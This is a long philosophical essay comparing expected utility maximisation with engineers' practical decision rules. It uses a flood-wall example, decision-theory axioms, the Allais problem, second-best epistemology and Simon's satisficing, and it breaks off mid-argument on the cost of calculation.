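# Expected Utility Maximisation and Practical Decision Procedures: Why Engineers and Philosophers Differ

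## Expected utility, decision procedures and the two professions

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Its central rule is to choose the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. The idea goes back to Blaise Pascal and Daniel Bernoulli, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Economists use the theory to explain why people buy insurance, and many philosophers treat it as the standard of rational choice. Engineers also face uncertainty when they set the height of a dam or the thickness of a beam, yet much of their practice looks quite unlike an expected utility calculation. They work with rough models and safety margins, and they often stop at a design that is good enough. Whether the two professions disagree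 about what a good decision is depends largely on what one thinks the theory is for.

A decision problem has *options*, the courses of action open to the agent; *states*, the conditions that she cannot control but that affect how things turn out; and *outcomes*, one for each pairing of an option with a state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, lays such a problem out as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state. The theory then needs two sets of numbers. The *probability* P(s) measures how confident the agent is that state s obtains, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The *utility* U(a,s) measures how strongly she prefers the outcome that option a brings about in state s, and her *utility function* is the scale that assigns these numbers. The expected utility of an option is

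EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a,s)

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. *Expected utility maximisation* means choosing an option with the highest expected utility.

Utilities must carry more information than a ranking, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 becomes 10, the four outcomes keep their order, but the second gamble's average rises to 5, which makes it the better one. Decision theorists therefore also measure the gaps between outcomes, by finding the gamble that an agent likes exactly as much as a sure thing. If someone is indifferent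 between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarter chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### The flood wall

Suppose a town on a river must decide how high to build a flood wall, and wants to minimise the total cost of construction and any later damage. It considers three walls and three kinds of flooding. Costs are in millions.

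| Wall | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Expected cost at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Expected cost at 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 50 | 210 | 42 | **26** |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | 90 | **36** | 33 |
| High | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If mild, moderate and severe flooding have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the Low wall has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 210 = 42. Medium has the lowest expected cost at 36, and High has the highest at 70. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, Low has the lowest expected cost, at 26 compared with 33 for Medium. The ranking changes because the Low wall costs 20 less than Medium under mild flooding, but 20 more under moderate flooding and 120 more under severe flooding. Each point of probability on a severe flood therefore offsets six points on a mild one. The High wall has the lowest expected cost only if a severe flood has a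 probability above two-thirds.

The calculation treats cost as negative utility, so U(a,s) is minus the number in the table, and the option with the lowest expected cost has the highest expected utility. (Statisticians do much the same when they use a *loss function*, which is a utility function with its sign reversed.) This assumes that the town is risk-neutral, meaning that losing an extra million is equally bad whether it has already lost ten million or two hundred million. People are seldom risk-neutral about large sums. crazy88's *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online primer, describes a choice between a million dollars for certain and an even chance of three million or nothing. The gamble is worth more money on average, 1.5 million, but for someone with no savings the utilities might be 0 for nothing, 1,000 for one million and 1,500 for three million. The sure million would then have the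 higher expected utility, 1,000 compared with 750 for the gamble.

The same thing can happen to the wall. Suppose a bill of 210 would bankrupt the town, and the harm of a bill grows with its square. At the probabilities that favoured the Low wall, the expected harm is now 2,660 for Low, 1,260 for Medium and 4,900 for High, so Medium is best after all. This shows only that the money and utility columns may differ and that somebody has to decide how, which is no objection to expected utility maximisation.

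The arithmetic is easy because the table supplies everything that a real town would have to find. It gives a full set of options, though the town might also buy out the lowest houses or lay foundations that could carry a higher wall later. It relies on a correct model, in which three kinds of flood represent every pattern of rainfall, the damage estimates are exact, and the wall does not affect the flood. In practice, a wall that narrows the channel may raise the water. The table also gives probabilities, although a short record of river levels may fit both sets equally well. Finally, it puts wrecked shops and drowned people on one utility scale, in millions, with no explanation of the conversion.

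The last assumption is that computation is free. Nine cells are easy to compute with. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot that keeps track of just fifty independent yes-or-no facts. Those facts can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a probability and a utility for each combination.

Decision theorists know that nobody fills in the complete table. As Thoma recounts, Savage called problems that specify everything that might matter to the agent "grand world" problems, and the philosopher James Joyce accepts that real agents solve coarser "small world" versions. Joyce requires that the agent have good reason to believe that the coarse problem and the complete one have the same solution. Thoma suggests, much as an engineer might, that even this may be too demanding for a theory meant to guide action.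 An agent might sensibly settle for a coarse problem whose answer she expects to be slightly wrong, because it is close enough and spares her further deliberation.

### Three uses of the formula

People use the formula in different ways, one of which is as *a description of coherent preferences*. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, her choices can always be described as maximising expected utility for some pair of probabilities and utilities, even if she doesn't know of either concept. An observer can then infer her beliefs and desires from her choices. Used this way, the theory tests only whether her preferences fit together, whatever her aims are.

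It can also serve as a *criterion of choice*, a standard that determines which option is right, whether or not anyone calculates expected utilities. By this standard, Medium is the right wall under the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 probabilities, even if the mayor picked it by tossing a coin.

Expected utility maximisation can also serve as a *decision procedure*, the steps an agent follows to reach a choice. Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset* recommends something close to this, as an unrealistic ideal that people can try to approximate. For example, if a traveller has a 1% chance of using insurance that refunds a $500 fare, the insurance is worth $5, so the traveller should not pay $10 for it.

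A theory that is good for one of these purposes may not be good for the others. Thoma notes that expected utility theory could be a good standard and a bad guide, if most people estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with simpler rules. José Luis Bermúdez goes much further in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which Buchak (2009) reviews under the same title. He argues that no single version of the theory can guide action, assess it and explain it. A theory that guides action has to use the agent's own beliefs, while an assessment may use facts that she lacks. He also argues that the purposes cannot be separated, because the only reason to bring our beliefs and desires into line with the theory is that we deliberate with them. If so, a theory that fails as a guide also fails as a standard.

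Buchak finds the incompatibility largely convincing, but doubts that the theory must fail as a standard for assessing decisions if it fails as a guide to making them. She points out that we assess how an agent sets up her problem, even though on Bermúdez's own account the agent cannot use the theory to deliberate about the setup. The flood wall example supports her. An outsider can fault the town for leaving the buy-out off its list, although calculations over the three walls could not have revealed the omission.

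### Criterion and procedure

The distinction between a criterion and a procedure is most familiar from moral philosophy, where it answered a complaint that engineers would recognise. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, considered the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics had objected that nobody can live by this view. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has, in effect, chosen to leave him. Critics also argued that the view leads to a regress. An agent who must choose between A and B had better calculate. But calculating is itself an act, C, which she could perform or omit, so she must first reflect on whether to do A, B or C. That reflection is a further act, D, which needs the same scrutiny.

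Bales replied, in an argument he also published in Polish (Bales 1973), that the critics had attacked a method and mistaken it for the theory. He did not look for a faster way to calculate. Critics and defenders had both wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts the theory's account of what makes acts right must also estimate and compare consequences case by case. One of his examples, borrowed from Richard Brandt, is a Frenchman in wartime England who wonders whether to heat his room more than the government has asked. The theory implies that he should do so if and only if no alternative would do more good. That answer may be correct and still not help him decide.

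Bales was writing about a moral theory that judges acts by their actual consequences. Expected utility theory uses the agent's own probabilities, which brings the criterion closer to what she can know, but the distinction still applies. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* presents expected utility maximisation as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a decision procedure itself. Schwarz goes further, with an example in which an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down and work out which is better before choosing. If working it out takes time or effort, turning one way or the other immediately will generally have a higher expected utility than doing the calculation, so the criterion can recommend against its own use as a procedure.

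Opponents have called this self-refuting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on consequentialism, replies with cases where nobody objects to separating the criterion from the decision procedure. Physics governs the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not solve equations before they swing. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best procedure may still be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

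People can consult the criterion when they choose among procedures or revise one that has served them badly, and some decisions are worth making by consulting it directly. This answers the better objection, that a criterion nobody consults has no practical use. Askell's *Act utilitarianism* suggests that the drawbacks of explicit calculation matter less in large-scale decisions, such as where to allocate a great deal of money. The town's decision about a flood wall is of this kind, because the town has months to make it and the sums involved are large enough to justify the expense of a careful analysis.

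Suppose a philosopher and an engineer are advising the town council. The philosopher holds that the right wall is the one with the lowest expected cost. The engineer proposes to build one metre above the highest flood on record. They may both be right, because she has stated a criterion and he has stated a procedure. If nobody can estimate the probabilities well, his procedure might keep expected costs lowest across many towns. Many apparent disagreements between the professions are of this kind. To find out whether a disagreement is real, we should ask the philosopher how she would actually choose a wall, and ask the engineer what would make his wall a mistake. If he answers that it would be a mistake if a cheaper wall served the town better on average, he shares her criterion. If he answers that no saving justifies any chance of ruin, however slight, he has a different criterion and the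 disagreement is real.

Engineered devices raise the same problem of interpretation. A thermostat switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. Its designer may have had a definite trade-off between comfort and fuel in mind, but that trade-off need not appear anywhere in the device. The essay *Selection vs Control* notes that an observer may have to infer a controller's utility function, and that more than one may fit. So if a procedure contains no utilities, that is only weak evidence that its designer rejects expected utility as a criterion.

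The claim that philosophers defend expected utility maximisation as an ideal while engineers do without it is empirical, and there is already some reason to doubt it. Thoma, a philosopher, allows that the theory may guide action badly. The computer scientists Schwarz describes build expected utility calculations into their models of artificial agents, and approximate them when exact calculations take too long.

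### Clarity, realism and robustness

We can compare the approaches on three grounds, regardless of who holds them. The first is *clarity*, the degree to which an approach defines what counts as a better choice, so that people with the same inputs reach the same ranking and can check each other's work. Expected utility maximisation does very well on this ground. Anyone can recompute the 36 in the flood-wall table, and those who object to the result must say which input is wrong or openly reject the rule. The rule "one metre above the record" makes it clear what to build, but much less clear why the margin should be one metre.

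*Realism* is the degree to which an agent has what an approach requires of her: the options, the model, the probabilities, the utilities and the time. Part of the difficulty comes from the theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savage's assumptions conflict when one tries to build a realistic model. Outcomes must include every detail that affects their value, so drinking lemonade in hot weather is a different outcome from drinking it in cold weather. Yet the agent must also have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields the outcome "drinking lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold.

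*Robustness* is the degree to which a choice still turns out acceptably when the inputs behind it are wrong. An approach can be clear but fragile, because a precise rule can be applied to a bad estimate as easily as to a good one. In the flood-wall case, trusting the wrong set of probabilities adds a modest amount to the average cost, 6 million for building Low when Medium was right and 7 million for the opposite mistake. Individual outcomes differ more. If the severe flood comes, the town pays 210 million with the Low wall and 90 million with the Medium wall.

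## Why many philosophers start from the ideal

An old argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding them up is that people who do so come out ahead in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this argument has lost some of its popularity. It also offers little support for using the method in a choice made only once, such as a town's decision about its only flood wall. Many philosophers prefer an argument that covers single choices. It starts from a few conditions on preferences that look hard to reject, and shows that anyone who meets them ranks her options as an expected utility maximiser would.

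### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first major result of this kind in 1944. It concerns *lotteries*, options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and pL + (1−p)N for a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
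- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1−p)N.
- *Independence*: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for any N and any p above zero.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she likes L at least as much as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

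The averaging follows from the axioms, as a sketch of the proof shows. On a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, continuity implies that every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that lottery. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery without changing the value of the whole. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. If Bangkok is worth a three-quarter chance of Cardiff, as in the earlier holiday example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth a three-eighths chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative each time.

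The continuity axiom implies that some chance of any outcome, however bad, is small enough to accept. Steele and Stefánsson, in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, argue that the many people who say they would never risk death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. An engineer who says that no saving justifies even the slightest chance of ruin is rejecting this axiom, and he needs to explain why he accepts the small risk of death in driving to work.

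Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is possible in a casino but not when a river might flood. Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from the agent's preferences, an idea that Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926. Savage's options are *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Suppose the mayor can bet on either a severe flood or drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten, with the same prize for winning either bet. If she prefers to bet on the flood, she presumably thinks its probability is above 0.1. An observer can close in on her exact probability by varying the proportion of red balls in the urn.

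Savage needed six axioms to make this work. Preferences must again be complete and transitive. The *sure-thing principle* replaces independence: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event fails to occur, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when it does occur. An outcome must be equally desirable in every state, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. She must prefer some outcome to another, and events must divide finely enough for their probabilities to be measured, which repeated coin tosses can ensure. If her preferences satisfy all six axioms, she ranks acts by their expected utility, relative to exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

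The mayor's bet shows how strong these conditions are. A town needs money more after a severe flood, so she might stake the prize on the flood even if she thought the red ball more likely. The sure-thing principle is also restrictive because, as Steele and Stefánsson explain, it is reasonable only if the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use her own lifespan as a state, because smoking shortens it. Similarly, a town cannot treat flood levels as fixed states if one of its walls affects them by narrowing the channel. Whoever draws up the table must therefore already have beliefs about what depends on what, although the theorem was meant to derive beliefs from preferences. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids this by weighting each outcome by its probability given the act, but the same preferences may then fit several probability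 functions.

### The money pump

The theorems are only as persuasive as their axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by enough to pay 1 for a swap. Starting with A, she pays 1 to exchange it for C, another 1 to exchange C for B, and another 1 to exchange B for A. She wanted to make every swap, yet she has A again and is 3 poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

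An agent who knows which offers are coming can escape this version of the argument. If she reaches the last swap, she will take it and finish with A, 3 poorer. So at the second swap she is choosing between keeping C, 1 poorer, and ending with A, 3 poorer. She prefers C, so she stops there. Philosophers have since revised the argument, but her preferences cause trouble even without a cunning trader. If someone offers her all three items at once, she will prefer one of the others to whichever she takes.

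Some philosophers deny that cyclic preferences must be mistaken. Steele and Stefánsson associate this view with Larry Temkin and illustrate it with someone who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, because a different feature stands out in each comparison. John Broome replies that how desirable a car is should not depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer gets, the description of the option should include it. I see nothing wrong with this reply as it applies to cars, but it has a drawback that I discuss below.

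### What the ideal makes clear

Return to the flood wall, and suppose that one councillor wants the High wall while the rest want Medium. Medium costs 30 million unless the flood is severe, when it costs 90 million. High costs 70 million whatever happens. High is therefore the better of the two only if

P(severe) × [harm(90) − harm(30)] > harm(70) − harm(30)

If a severe flood has a probability of 0.1, the rise in the bill from 30 to 90 must be more than ten times as bad as the rise from 30 to 70. The councillor must think either that severe floods are more likely than her colleagues believe, or that very large bills are far worse than they believe, unless she is considering something the table leaves out. River records can help settle the first disagreement but not the second, which is about values. Because the theory treats beliefs and values separately, the council can find out which disagreement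 it is having.

The council can also use the theory to calculate what a shortcut costs. A cautious council might simply choose the wall with the smallest worst-case bill, which is High. At probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this rule costs 34 million more on average than building Medium. The council may still follow the rule, knowing the extra cost.

The council can also calculate how much evidence is worth. Suppose it gives equal credence to the two sets of probabilities in the table, and a survey would reveal which is right. Without the survey, the best choice is Low, at an average cost of 34 million. With it, the council would build Medium in one case and Low in the other, at an average cost of 31 million, so the survey is worth up to 3 million. I. J. Good proved a related general result in 1967, that an expected utility maximiser will always look at free, relevant evidence before choosing.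 The proof assumes that she updates her probabilities in the standard Bayesian way.

### Does the argument support the ideal?

None of this shows that anyone should calculate expected utilities, since an agent could satisfy every axiom by instinct. The theorems may not even show that expected utility gives her a reason to prefer anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *formalists*, who think a utility function is only a convenient way to represent preferences, from *realists*, who think it measures something real, such as strength of desire. If the formalists are right, the agent cannot consult her utility function to discover what she prefers, because it only records the preferences she already has. She might be able to consult it on the realist view, but she would still need an argument that strength of desire is the quantity she should average.

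Defenders can grant that the theory is a criterion of choice and still use it. People find some comparisons easy and others bewildering, so an agent can fix her utilities by judging simple lotteries and then work out which option those judgements commit her to in a complicated case. If she cannot accept the answer, she must give up at least one of her judgements or one of the axioms, though the theory does not determine which.

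A more damaging objection is that the theory is empty, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. The objection draws its strength from a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
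| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. The last column is the same within each pair, so it drops out of both comparisons. An expected utility maximiser prefers L2 only if 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and prefers L3 only if the inequality is reversed. No utility function satisfies both conditions, and the pair of preferences violates independence.

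Some philosophers respond by giving up independence, while others redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse, they say, than winning nothing when that was always likely, so the $0 in L1 is a different outcome from the $0 in L3 and the inconsistency disappears. Broome makes the same move with the cars. The problem is that anyone accused of inconsistency can make it, and if it can excuse every violation, the theory forbids nothing. The victim of the money pump, for example, might say that A acquired by a swap is a different thing from A before the swap, and that she got what she paid for.

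Steele and Stefánsson set out two replies. The first restricts which differences between outcomes count. A description of the outcomes might have to fit the agent's other attitudes without becoming too complicated, or rely only on differences that a person could reasonably care about. The second accepts the charge and treats the theory as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. That may be enough for an economist describing shoppers, but a philosopher who wants to say that the town built the wrong wall needs the first reply.

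Once the outcomes are fixed, the theory rules out cyclic preferences, since no three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). We can also test the trader's excuse by checking whether she pays for pointless swaps elsewhere. But we have to judge from outside the theory whether two outcomes are relevantly the same, so the axioms are less self-sufficient than they first appear.

Completeness is the axiom philosophers are most willing to drop. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent must be able to compare a policy that makes two more people literate with one that lets two more people reach the age of sixty. Economists who define preference as choice avoid the problem, because an agent who must choose will choose something. But if preferences are judgements, she may have none. The flood-wall table requires a judgement of this kind, because it puts shops and lives on one scale.

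Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists reply that preferences may have gaps as long as they are *coherently extendible*, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking any of the other requirements. Several utility functions may then represent her preferences, one for each way of filling the gaps. Suppose the council cannot decide whether the harm of a bill grows in proportion to its size or to the square of its size. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the answer determined whether Low or Medium was the better wall. High came last either way, so the council can still rule it out, but it must choose between Low and Medium on some other basis. Allowing gaps is a sensible retreat, but it gives up part of the clarity that made the ideal attractive.

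### Is closer always better?

Even if the axioms describe perfect rationality, nobody's preferences and beliefs satisfy them all. The ideal might still matter because people can approach it. Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better. Jackson summarises this idea in *Settling the Unsettled* as the claim that the more rational you are, the more of rationality's benefits you get.

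Someone who knows that a coin is fair might still believe heads to degree 0.5 and tails to degree 0.7. Her beliefs are *incoherent* because they add up to 1.2 rather than 1. If she pays 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 on heads and 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 on tails, she spends 1.20 and is certain to get back only 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* recounts Staffel's central result: for any incoherent beliefs, some way of moving them towards coherence is guaranteed to make them more accurate and reduce their exposure to Dutch books. Lowering both numbers by 0.1, for example, reduces her total error, measured by squared distance from the truth, from 0.74 to 0.72 if the coin lands heads and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it lands tails. Konek thinks the strategy needs a small adjustment, but that does not affect these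 figures.

The result promises that *some* route towards coherence is an improvement. Our bettor may take another. Suppose she trusts her 0.7 for tails and restores coherence by cutting heads to 0.3:

| Beliefs in heads, tails | Guaranteed loss | Expected loss to a bettor who knows the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

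The losses are for one ticket on each side of the coin, which she will buy or sell at the price set by her beliefs. At first, her beliefs did not add up to 1, and her belief in tails did not match the known chance. She fixed the sum by changing her belief in heads, which had been accurate, and kept her inaccurate belief in tails. This eliminated the guaranteed loss but doubled the expected loss.

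Economists call this pattern the theory of the second best. When one condition for the best result fails, satisfying the others may make things worse. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* argues that such problems can arise in Bayesian settings. They can also arise in flood defence, where a designer might underestimate floods but habitually add a metre of height that no calculation supports. A reviewer who removes the metre without correcting the estimates makes the town less safe, even though the method is now more principled.

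The metre is an example of what DiPaolo, in *Second best epistemology* (2019), calls a norm of compensation. Such norms are rules for how imperfect agents should allow for their faults, whereas norms of perfection set out what an agent must do to be perfect. Staffel similarly argued in *Should I pretend I'm perfect?* (2017) that non-ideal agents who revise their beliefs by the ideal rules do not always get the best results.

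Compensation also makes distance from the ideal harder to measure. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, points out that a fair comparison requires an ideal counterpart with the same evidence. If I know which side a coin landed on and you do not, the ideal belief for me is no guide to yours. Someone who learns that she makes the usual mistakes about probability, and compensates well by deferring to experts, knows that she is not ideally rational. An ideal agent cannot know this about herself, because it would be false. The person who compensates therefore has no ideal counterpart with her evidence, and so no distance to minimise. Daoust concludes that approximation cannot justify the ideal in every case, though it may do so in many.

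Even if the evidence matches, it may be unclear which part of a real agent to compare with the ideal. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. An option she won't take has reversed her choice between the other two. One model explains this by assuming that she has stable preferences but observes them only through noisy samples. The inferior noodles are then some evidence of how much she likes the better ones. A second model uses the same mathematics and predicts the same choices, but identifies her preferences with her disposition to draw those samples.

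The first diner has consistent preferences and does her best with limited access to them, but her choices do not always reflect them, whereas the second diner's choices always reflect her preferences, which are not consistent in the same way. Aronowitz argues that the ideal does not determine which diner comes closer to it. An ideal agent has consistent preferences and always chooses according to them, so the theory never required weighing one virtue against the other. The theory also does not describe the agent's inner workings, so it can be used to evaluate both a biology laboratory and a traffic control system. Given probabilities and utilities, it can rank the dishes or the walls. To rank imperfect ways of choosing among them, one also has to know what resources each one uses and how it tends to fail.

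## When calculation has a cost

Anyone who has the flood-wall table can do the arithmetic in a minute, but compiling the table might take a team of engineers a year, and the river could flood before they finish. A town that spends time and money finding options, estimating damage and comparing results gives up part of what it hopes to gain by choosing well. A defender of expected utility maximisation can count these losses among the outcomes and carry on maximising. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, thought people usually do something simpler.

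### Satisficing

McSweeney (2010), in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, traces Simon's theory to a 1953 study that Simon wrote for the RAND Corporation and revised for publication in 1955. In the 1955 paper, Simon saw no evidence that, in choices of any complexity, people make or could make the computations that expected utility maximisation requires.

He therefore replaced the utility scale with one with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The *aspiration level* is the boundary between them. The agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it, a procedure Simon later named *satisficing*. In one of his examples, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If buyers come one at a time and she has to answer each before she meets the next, she never has to choose between an offer of $16,000 and one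 of $25,000, so it need not be irrational to treat them as equally good. A chess player who finds a forced mate likewise plays it without checking whether another move would also win.

The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A search that fails at first will therefore usually succeed eventually. The agent can also respond to failure by looking for options she had not considered. Simon suggested that a more persistent agent widens her search, while a less persistent one lowers her aspiration level.

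She can also set several thresholds at once. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can require a minimum of each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Suppose the town council wants no flood bill above 100 million. Medium and High both pass, so its choice depends on which wall it examines first. If it also wants a bill of at most 40 million after mild flooding, only Medium passes, and the council has chosen a wall without using any probabilities. If it insists that no bill exceed 60 million, every wall fails, and the council must either consider other options, perhaps buying out the lowest houses, or accept a larger bill.

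This is much easier than computing an expected cost, but somebody still has to choose the 100 and the 40. A council that sets them carelessly can rule out a wall that would serve the town better on average, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake. (Robust satisficing, a method for cases without agreed probabilities, applies thresholds across many possible futures.)

Simple rules can also depend on favourable surroundings to work well. In a 1956 sequel, Simon asked how simple a mechanism of choice could be and still produce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". Where good options are common, an animal or a person can do well by taking the first one that meets its needs.

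### A simplified optimum or a realistic compromise

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways of making a hard problem manageable. An analyst can simplify the model until she can compute its optimum, or she can keep more of the real world in the model and look for an answer that is good enough. Neither method is better in general. Simon counted both as satisficing, because the optimum of a simplified model is at best a satisfactory answer to the real problem.

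Simon's own work on factories provides an example. A firm with fluctuating orders can keep its production and workforce steady by holding stock, but stock is expensive. Finding the best policy usually takes far too much computation, because such planning problems grow quickly with the number of contingencies. Simon and his colleagues assumed that every cost was quadratic. Under that assumption, the best rule is a simple linear formula, and the firm needs to know only the expected value of future sales.

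A one-period version shows why. If a factory makes q units, demand turns out to be D, and the mismatch costs (q − D)², the expected cost is

(q − mean demand)² + variance of demand

Under the quadratic model, the factory should make the mean demand, because it cannot change the variance. But suppose a missing unit costs 9, an unsold unit costs 1, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Making the mean, 50, then has an expected cost of 125. The true optimum is 90, with an expected cost of 45, and a manager who simply makes 75 "to be on the safe side" has an expected cost of 56. Her rule of thumb beats the model's answer because it allows for missing units costing more than unsold ones, which the model leaves out. If both cost 1, making the mean is better, with an expected cost of 25 compared with 31 for her rule.

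Optimal solutions to simplified problems have often been good enough to be useful in practice. Simon reported some agreement that American firms had cut their average inventories significantly by adopting formal procedures for deciding when and how much to reorder.

### When the threshold is optimal

A satisficer can sometimes calculate her threshold. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon showed how the house seller could set her acceptance price to maximise her expected receipts. Each day's price should equal what she can expect to get if she refuses that day's offers and sets all her later prices optimally. If she must sell by a certain day, she can calculate the prices by working backwards from that day.

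An example with no final day is easier to follow. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier offers were, and that each look at an offer costs 0.02. If the seller holds an offer of r, one more look gains her x − r when the new offer x is higher, and nothing otherwise. Her expected gain is the average of x − r over the offers above r:

∫ᵣ¹ (x − r) dx = (1 − r)²/2

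She should look again if this exceeds 0.02 and otherwise stop. The two are equal when (1 − r)² = 0.04, so r = 0.8. One offer in five is at least that high, so she expects to look five times, at a total cost of 0.10. The offer she accepts averages 0.9, which leaves a net value of 0.8. This equals the threshold, as Simon's rule requires, because the lowest offer she should accept is worth exactly as much as continuing to search.

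| Threshold | Expected looks | Average accepted offer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| **0.8** | **5** | **0.90** | **0.80** |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Someone watching the seller could not tell whether she was satisficing or maximising. In 1961 the economist George Stigler made search part of ordinary maximisation. In his example, a used-car buyer should keep looking until the cost of another look equals its expected return. On this view, satisficing is expected utility maximisation with the cost of search included.

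Simon had shown the formal equivalence himself but did not think it settled the matter. To compute her threshold, the seller needs what the 1955 paper calls "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers on every later day. Someone who finds the original choice too complex is unlikely to have that information. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

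Suppose that offers actually range only from 0 to 0.75. A seller who holds out for 0.8 will never sell, and will keep paying 0.02 for every look. If she lowers her threshold to 0.6 after ten refusals, she will have spent 0.20 on those ten looks, and can expect to spend another 0.10 on five more before selling for 0.675. Her expected net value is therefore 0.375, which is less than the 0.58 she could have expected had she known the true range, but much better than searching forever. If offers do go up to 1, she loses little by planning to lower her threshold. The chance of ten refusals is then about 11%, and the lower threshold reduces her net value by 0.05 when she uses it, so her average loss is about 0.005.

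A Bayesian can reply that the seller should have spread her probability over several possible ranges and updated it after each offer. That would be better still, but it makes the calculation harder, and the threshold was meant to avoid a hard calculation. Simon also accepted that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that treats both as approximations. The comparison above used expected net value as that criterion. The seller does not have to compute it, but whoever recommends a rule to her needs some such standard.

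### Does calculating ever pay?

Including the cost of thought in the calculation leads to a stranger difficulty. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, sets out the argument behind his example of the agent who can turn left, turn right, or first work out which is better. If the result of the calculation does not depend on the state of the world, the expected utility of calculating is

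P(result is Left) × EU(Left) + P(result is Right) × EU(Right) − cost

A weighted average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so once the agent subtracts the cost, calculating must be worse than at least one of the direct options.

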